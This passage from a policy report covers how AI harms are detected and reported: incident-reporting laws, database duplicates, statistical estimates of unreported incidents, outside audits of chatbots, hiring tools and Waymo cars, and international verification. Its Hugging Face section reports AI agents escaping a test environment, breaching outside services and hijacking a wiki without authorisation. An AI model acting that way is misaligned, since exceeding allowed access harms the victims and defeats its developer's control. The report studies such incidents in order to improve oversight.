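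An outsider can't tell from this how well the rules work. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information on how developers respond to breaches of their policies, or on whether they give users reasons or a way to appeal. A stronger rule on access would have the provider log each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and why, and let an outside auditor examine a sample of those records, so that reviewers who browse out of curiosity risk getting caught.

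Deciding how long to keep conversations is harder, because deleting them protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If the provider deletes all conversations after 30 days, its detector will have no record of the start of a user's two-month decline, and the user's family may have no proof of what the chatbot told him. Keeping everything for years would put every user's privacy at risk to protect a few. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep flagged ones for a fixed period, and let users save their own copies.

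OpenAI's safety summaries are another compromise, since the company can keep a short note for a limited time instead of relying on the full conversation. The notes can be wrong, though. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note wrongly describes a novelist's violent plot as a personal plan, the novelist might get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why. Users should be able to see and correct these notes, except where that would put someone else in danger.

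Appeals work best for decisions that the provider can reverse. The provider can restore a closed account within days if a second reviewer who had no part in the ban finds that it was a mistake. But a police visit can't be undone, so the second reviewer should read a case before the provider refers it to the police, unless the danger is too immediate to allow a delay.

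## Collecting reports of incidents and complaints

A provider that finds a problem through its own monitoring can fix it without telling anyone. Regulators, customers and the people harmed find out only if somebody reports it, and until recently few laws required that. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose models. California followed in January 2026. Voluntary reporting was patchy. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency found that only three of 13 regularly reported incidents.

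### What a reporting scheme has to settle

Suppose the letting-agent firm's assistant tells a tenant to leave within a week when the law gives her two months. If she moves out, she has been harmed. If a letting agent spots the mistake in time, it is a near miss, but the assistant has the same fault. A scheme that collects only reports of harm will leave out the near miss, which would have revealed the fault without anyone being harmed.

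For decades, American pilots have been able to report near misses to a confidential system run by the space agency NASA, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Requiring similar reports about AI could easily produce too many, because chatbots constantly make harmless mistakes. One workable compromise is to require a report whenever a named safeguard fails, even if no damage follows. An example would be a model reaching a network that its developer meant to keep it off.

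The next choice is who has to report. The provider knows the model best, but a deployer or a victim often sees the harm first. If only the provider has to report, nobody is required to report the incidents it misses. The regulator will get duplicate reports when several organisations have to report, and it needs a way to match them.

Reports should go to a body that can act on them, but people tend to be more candid with one that can't punish them. US aviation addressed this by having NASA collect the reports instead of the regulator.

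Reporting deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy, which a scheme can reduce by asking for a short notice first and a full account later. If the deadline is counted from when the provider discovers the incident, a provider with poor monitoring gets more time.

The contents of the reporting form determine what anyone can learn from the reports. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It omits the model's version, the number of people harmed and what the developer has done in response. Without version numbers, officials may not realise that two reports concern the same fault.

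A reporting scheme also needs rules on who may read the reports. Secrecy protects security details and makes companies more willing to write frankly, but it also stops other companies from learning about faults their own systems may have. Officials could see the full report, other developers could see a description of the technical fault, and the public could see a short account that names the product.

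### The main schemes compared

| Scheme and who reports | What they must report | Deadline | Who can read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Officials; closed to public-records requests; first public summary due 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
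| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Authorities | In practice from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
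| EU code of practice: signatories covered by Article 55 | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | Voluntary |
| US vehicle crashes: makers and operators of automated vehicles, to the road-safety regulator | Crashes, if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact | 5 days for severe crashes; monthly for minor ones involving driverless cars | The public, with some details removed | Since 2021; terms amended in June 2025 |
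| US medical devices: manufacturers, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | The public, with personal details removed | In force |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73's reporting duty. The July amendment didn't change that date directly, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty has little to apply to until those rules take effect. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, adds that a provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the incident and its system, and that the first report may be incomplete.

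The EU defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The last category could cover the woman whose application the hiring tool scored unfairly. Once the reporting duty applies to hiring tools, a vendor that discovers its tool discriminates would have to report it even if no applicant had complained. The definition excludes near misses because it requires harm.

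Leaving out near misses fits poorly with the duty's stated purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns, and near misses would give the earliest warnings. A law can require reports of near misses, as the FDA's rule on repeatable malfunctions does. SB 53 requires them only for some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

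Vehicle reports have the most usable definition in the table. Two people will nearly always agree on whether an airbag went off or an ambulance took someone to hospital, but they could easily disagree about whether harm was "serious".

### What car and device reports have led to

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published its first crash data in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 392 of cars with driver assistance, in which a human must keep watching the road. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but it had many more such cars on the road than its rivals, and its cars automatically sent it crash data, while some competitors received no such data from theirs. The regulator warned against using the totals to compare companies, and a ranking based on them would have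 penalised Tesla partly for having better monitoring.

Reports can still lead to repairs. In May 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after 22 reports of its cars hitting objects or apparently breaking traffic rules. Waymo had filed some of them under the crash-reporting order. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody had been hurt in those collisions, so a scheme that collected only reports of injuries would not have revealed the pattern.

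The crash reports also depend on companies telling the truth. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. The regulator could catch the omission because there was video of the crash, but when an incident happens inside an AI developer, the developer may control all the evidence.

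The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. In 2024, users of an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care reported that it was shutting down early. The pump's phone app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. By mid-April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths, and it told users to install a corrected version of the app. The reports led to a specific fix because they named the product and users could say which version they had.

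The number of reports can be a misleading measure of harm. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips Respironics filed 30 reports that it linked to crumbling foam in its breathing machines. It recalled the machines in June 2021, and within about three years the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports. Worsening foam alone can't explain so large an increase. Publicity told patients and doctors what to look for, and many of the later reports may describe illnesses with other causes.

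### Who learned of the Hugging Face incident, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the public on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI.

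According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating on 19 July after a security alert and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services and that it was still notifying the services' owners.

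The victim, Hugging Face, therefore announced the attack at least three days before the provider knew it had anything to report. If the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches ran from 20 July, it would have expired on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face's announcement. Requiring victims to report attacks by AI agents would have given regulators an earlier warning, but not the name of the responsible company.

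*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

OpenAI's report didn't have to reach Benifei, because the Act requires providers to report to the AI Office, not to legislators, and the office has to protect confidential information. His complaint is therefore less that OpenAI broke the rule than that the rule leaves the public and its representatives waiting for the company's own announcement. The AI Office could have published a two-sentence notice that it had received a report and was looking into it, and this would not have helped any attacker. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares,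 2026) reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, described Europe's response as "silence".

Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably falls outside the duty because the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Their view is supported by the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, since that model was already on sale in Europe, as Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. If only the prototype had been involved, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been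 no smaller.

American legislators could create the same gap. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, cites the incident as a reason for action. But the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this incident began in a structured test. The draft dates from 13 July, so its drafters may not have had time to reconsider the exemption. A better rule would exempt only events that stay within the test.

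Two less damaging incidents were harder for the reporting rules to handle. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages. Outside researchers revealed the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission had received a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it, although the timing determines whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted the Commission's spokesman, but the quote doesn't make clear which incident the report was about. Any such report is confidential, so outsiders can't confirm whether it exists.

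The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing serious to report, but a developer that decides for itself what is serious will tend to judge unclear cases in its own favour. The same week, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unintended behaviour and introduced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

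In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. An incident report is most useful when an official reads it critically and asks for what is missing. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a company has one less reason to keep it vague.

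### Public databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database. Its editors check submissions and group news stories about the same event under a single number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on software. The software collects news stories, and an AI model summarises them and labels each event an incident, meaning that it caused harm, or a hazard, meaning that it plausibly could have. The hazard label allows the monitor to record near misses, which most compulsory schemes leave out.

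Automation makes the OECD's coverage wide but its incident counts unreliable. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, was the first of at least four entries on the same event. A second followed on 25 July and a third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), on 28 July. The fourth, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), merged the event with incidents at Meta and Anthropic, so a reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face. Counting these entries would give four incidents instead of one, so researchers should remove such duplicates before studying trends.

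The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, so that different countries' records can be compared. If governments adopt it, it would help match duplicate reports. The European Commission has said it wants its reporting rules to fit with both the framework and the monitor.

Both databases depend heavily on the press, so they contain many reports of celebrity deepfakes and few of rejected job applications. The distressed man's conversations would probably appear in either database only if his family went to a journalist or a court.

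### Estimating what nobody reported

Researchers can estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two lists, much as a city could estimate how many AI tools its agencies had failed to declare. Suppose a regulator's files contain 60 incidents from one year and a hospital association's contain 40, with 12 incidents on both lists. The regulator has 12 of the association's 40, or 30%, so its 60 should be about 30% of the total:

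*N* = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

Together the lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 appear on neither. An official who relied only on the regulator's files would see fewer than a third of the cases.

The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists, and chance can easily shift so small a number. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 120 to 265 incidents in total. At the lower end, the two lists would have missed only about 30.

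Dependence between the lists can cause a larger error, and collecting more data doesn't fix it. Suppose the association copied six of the 12 shared incidents from the regulator's files. It found only 34 incidents by itself, six of which were also in the regulator's files, so the better estimate is (60 × 34) / 6 = 340. Copying inflated the overlap, which made the estimated total too low. Even without copying, the estimate is too low if both lists draw on the same newspapers, or if severe incidents are more likely to reach both.

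In an extreme case, some incidents have no chance of reaching either list. If 300 patients were harmed by systems that neither they nor their doctors knew about, the calculation would still give 200, because it estimates only the number of incidents that could have reached the lists.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. If hospitals send an incident to one body precisely because they haven't told the other, the overlap will be too small. Poor matching has a similar effect. If three more incidents were on both lists under different descriptions, the true overlap would be 15 and the estimate would fall to 160. (Duplicates like the OECD's would distort the list totals as well.)

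For AI incidents, the biggest sources of error are probably that both lists rely on news reports and that severe cases are more likely to appear on both, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. A third list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims, would help test this. If incidents in the insurance records appear on each of the first two lists less often than the method predicts, those two lists were probably missing the same cases.

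### What an ordinary person can report

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission opened three channels for contacting it, as 高 reported. Any person or organisation can use the public one to complain about a suspected breach within the office's remit. The distressed man's family could use it to complain about the chatbot's provider. They should save the conversation first and give the dates, the product and, if they can find it, the model's name. The office considers complaints when deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't have to rule on the man's case.

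Another of the three channels is for companies that build on someone else's model. The letting-agent firm could use it to complain if its supplier withheld technical documentation that the Act entitles the firm to see. A complaint may be the firm's best chance of getting an answer from a supplier thousands of times its size, but it could also damage a relationship the firm depends on.

Complaints about hiring tools and other high-risk systems will mostly go to national authorities. In March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact. For now, a job applicant may do better to complain to her country's equality body, which already handles discrimination complaints and doesn't require her to prove that AI was involved.

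In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law, the state must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. A member of the public who files a report may therefore hear nothing back, and most personal harms won't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Officials can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public will have to wait for the yearly summary, which, according to CalMatters, won't identify the models involved.

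Reporting a problem with a car or a medical device is more straightforward. An American driver can file a complaint with the road-safety regulator, and a patient can report a faulty device to the FDA. Neither agency usually resolves the individual's own case, but both publish the reports they receive with personal details removed, so a patient can check whether others have had the same problem. She may not know that AI read her scan, or which version did, so she may want to ask the hospital to file a report too.

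A patient whose operation was cancelled after a cyberattack knows only that the hospital's computers were down, which is too little to fill in an incident report. The hospital may know how the attackers got in, and the AI model's developer may know that someone used a suspicious account that week. Nobody can connect these facts unless the hospital's and the developer's reports reach the same official.

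### Employees who know about an incident

Some incidents are visible only to the people who work at the developer. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, but it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who see evidence of a problem, such as salespeople or engineers on other teams, must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. According to the National Law Review, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, which matters when the employer can spend heavily on lawyers.

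The AI Office's third channel takes confidential reports from people who work with AI providers. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. This broader coverage is an advantage over SB 53, because AI companies give a lot of testing and review work to contractors.

An investigator can't easily ask the sender of an anonymous report for documents or judge whether the sender is acting on a grudge. A channel that lets the two exchange messages without revealing the sender's name solves much of this problem. In a small team, though, the details of the report may be enough to identify the sender, so the investigator should ask the developer for a broad set of records instead of the one document that only three people have seen.

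A regulator can also use whistleblowers' reports to check the official ones. If an employee describes an incident that the developer never reported, the regulator can ask how the developer classified it and who made that decision. The regulator would learn more about missing reports from a few such cases than from an estimate based on two lists, because it would find out why the developer hadn't reported the incidents.

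## Finding harm from outside the company

Researchers, journalists and public bodies can also look for harm without waiting for a company or its employees to report it. They rarely get the access that METR has at Anthropic. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) notes that when auditors can't query an algorithm directly, they have to judge it from information they gather about its behaviour.

### Scripted questions about voting

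The simplest outside test is to ask a system a fixed list of questions and compare its answers with the correct ones. Before the November 2026 US elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good did this with seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the project had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 races by late October. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and between questions in English and Spanish.

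*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported that 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

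Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, since a test should run a system the way people use it. The nonprofit could settle the matter by putting the same questions to both interfaces in the same week and publishing the answers. But a fault in the developer interface still matters, because other companies build products on it and voters use those products too.

The error rate also depends on what the tester counts as an error. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers could explain much of the difference from 14%. The Washington Post set a harder task, asking six chatbots to write complete voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, reported that ChatGPT listed a Missouri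 Senate race that didn't exist. They traced many of the chatbots' errors to websites that appeared to be partly AI-made.

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can reveal changes that a single test would miss. In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November, according to Fortune (2025). But Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can differ between users, so tests run from new accounts may not show what a particular voter sees.

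A wrong answer also doesn't always mislead someone. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines. That is reassuring about political knowledge in general, but less so about voting logistics, where one wrong date can keep someone from voting. A link to the official election website would let the voter catch the mistake, but the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official site.

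### Matched pairs of applicants

A tester can check answers to voting questions for accuracy, but has no answer key for who deserves an interview. The tester can instead send pairs of fictitious job applications that differ in only one respect, such as whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's first name.

Suppose a researcher runs 500 such pairs through the tool that scored the woman applying to the accounts department, with these results:

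| | Woman's application passes | Woman's application fails |
|---|---|---|
| Man's application passes | 60 pairs | 45 pairs |
| Man's application fails | 25 pairs | 370 pairs |

The tool treated both applicants alike in 430 pairs, which say nothing about which sex it favours. The evidence is in the other 70. If the tool favoured neither sex, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about 35 would go each way. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

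χ² = (45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 400 / 70 ≈ 5.7

A tool with no preference would produce a value at least this large in about 2 of every 100 tests (p ≈ 0.02), so the researcher has fairly good evidence that the tool favours men's names on applications like these. The size of the preference is much less certain. Applications with men's names passed 21% of the time and those with women's names 17%, a gap of 4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3.

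The women's impact ratio is 0.17 / 0.21, or 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. An official bias audit with the same figures would cause no concern, but it also couldn't show whether the men were better qualified. Here the qualifications are identical, so they can't explain the gap.

This design can produce misleading results. A first name can suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as sex, so the researcher needs to use many names. The tool might also mark down the second of two nearly identical applications as a duplicate, so the researcher should randomize which one goes first.

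The result doesn't show whether any one woman was rejected because of her name. The tool rejected 415 of the women's applications, but the male twin passed in only 45 of those cases (11%) and failed in the other 370. An equality body with access to the tool could test this for the woman in the example by running her application again under a man's name. If it passes, and the tool always gives the same application the same score, then her name caused the rejection.

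Testing a hiring tool is harder for an outside researcher who has no access to it. An employer would notice 1,000 fictitious applicants for one job, so the researcher would have to spread them over hundreds of vacancies. The researcher would also see only who was offered an interview, which depends on the recruiter as well as the software. Such a test is better at revealing discrimination across many employers than at proving a case against one. It also wastes recruiters' time, which is a reason to keep it no larger than necessary and to decline any interviews quickly.

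### Donated records and the EU's data-access law

The distressed man's trouble built up over weeks of real conversation, so invented users are a poor way to study it. Researchers can instead ask people like him, or their families, to donate the chat records. Adler could analyse the conversation that drew Allan Brooks into a delusion because Brooks shared it.

Donated records show what a system did in real use, but they are a poor guide to how often. Suppose 1% of users have had a harmful conversation and are five times as likely as other users to donate. Harmful conversations will then make up nearly 5% of the donations. Donations can also understate how common harm is, since the most isolated users may never hear of the project. Long private chats also often contain the secrets of friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

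Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a way to get data on all users of the largest platforms and search engines. It applies to those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the authority in the country where the platform is based. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. Their research must concern risks to society in the EU, such as a recommendation system that steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm.

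If the authority approves, the platform must hand over the data. It has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A separate provision gives researchers access to data that are already public, without the full vetting. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing that access.

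The platform prepares the data itself, so researchers have to trust that nothing is missing. They can partly check this against donated records. If a donor's phone shows a video that should be in the platform's data and isn't, the data are incomplete.

For the people in this report's examples, the larger problem is the law's scope. The law doesn't cover vendors of hiring tools, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately.

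### School buses in Austin

Some AI systems leave evidence in the physical world that their makers don't control. In 2024 the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, and drivers who illegally passed a stopped bus began to get citations. In autumn 2025 the district found that some of the vehicles filmed passing illegally were Waymo's driverless taxis.

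FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district searched its footage for these incidents only after a similar one in Atlanta had prompted a federal investigation. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing.

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo refused, but on 5 December it agreed to a recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

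Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five later violations may have involved cars that did not yet have it.

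So the district wasn't the first to find the fault, and the December recall installed nothing new. It's hard to say how much the footage influenced Waymo. Its safety board decided on the recall twelve days after the district's letter, but a federal investigation was also under way. The recall still mattered because it turned Waymo's assurance that it had fixed the problem into a formal claim that a regulator could test.

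The cameras soon gave reason to doubt that claim. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, described one of the later ones in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The November fix to the car's judgment about blocking buses could not have prevented this violation.

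Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The footage can prove that Waymo's cars broke the law, but nobody can tell from it whether they did so more often than human drivers without also knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The regulator must be counting many later incidents, since 14 of the district's first 19 came before Waymo's letter of 5 November. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The problem may now be rare, but a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer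 catches the violation, and few school buses run in the summer.

### Whether public findings change products

The best-known example of outsiders finding harm in AI systems is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph of their face. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the study as an outside audit that pressured companies to act.

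In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three products to see whether the results had changed, and added two companies that the original study had not named.

| Company | Error rate on darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
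| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This is good evidence that public criticism helped, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew how the researchers tested, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

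It is harder to tell whether outside testing has improved chatbots' answers about voting. PBS carried a report on an early 2024 test in which Google's chatbot got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong. In the October 2026 test, the overall error rate was 14%. But the two tests used different questions, and models have improved at almost everything since 2024, so the improvement can't be credited to the testers. To measure the testers' influence, researchers would need to test companies that the published results name and companies they don't, before and after publication, and keep some of the questions secret.

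Outsiders have more influence when someone with power takes up their findings. Austin's school district couldn't order Waymo off the road, but federal investigators could demand an explanation. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave outside auditors its data after people raised concerns about its algorithm. The auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect, and the affected students got recourse. DUO could change its own decisions, but a researcher who publishes a finding about an uncooperative company has to hope that customers, journalists or a regulator will act on it.

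### Legal protection for researchers

Many of these tests break a company's terms of use, which often forbid fake accounts and automated queries. In the United States, researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One group that wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to look for discrimination challenged the law in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a site's terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act.

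That ruling doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small research group may avoid a subject if it can't afford the legal fees, even for a case it would win.

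The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not help someone who tests a hiring tool for sex bias.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt protections that cover only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. They also want anyone who causes real damage during a test to remain liable for it.

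Deciding who counts as acting in good faith is difficult. A company that decides for itself can exclude its critics, but if a researcher's word is enough, criminals trying to break into a hospital's network can say they were doing research. Written conditions, applied by someone other than the company, would be fairer to both sides. A researcher might have to use only test accounts or consenting volunteers, keep a record of every query, and report a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. Someone who finds that a hiring tool favours men could publish at once, because that isn't the kind of dangerous flaw that has to be reported privately first.

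## Checking large-scale AI computing across borders

An outside researcher can send test applications to a foreign company's hiring tool, but can't find out what AI models that company or its government is training in data centres. Other governments may need to know, because one country's rules can't protect its patients if a model trained elsewhere can help criminals break into hospital computer systems or can escape its developer's control.

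### Why rivals would want proof

A country that limits its own AI takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Suppose two rivals consider an agreement to hold back dangerous models. Compared with an unrestricted race, each gains 4 points if both keep the agreement, and loses 10 if it keeps the agreement while the other secretly breaks it. If *q* is the chance that the other side cheats in secret, agreeing pays on average only when

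4 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* > 0

so *q* has to be below 4/14, or about 29%. The points are invented, but they show how two countries can both refuse a deal that would benefit both. Checks that expose cheating early lower *q*. This has happened before: Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

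An agreement of this kind could protect the hospital patient by requiring tests and safeguards for the most capable models wherever they are built. It would not protect the woman applying to the accounts department, because a hiring tool can run on a handful of chips, too few for international inspectors to check.

### What an inspector has to establish

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Operators of large data centres would declare, confidentially, which chips they own and what they used them for. An inspector would then have to establish four things:

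1. The operator really did the work it declared, with the model, data and code it named.
2. The declared work complies with the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the rules.

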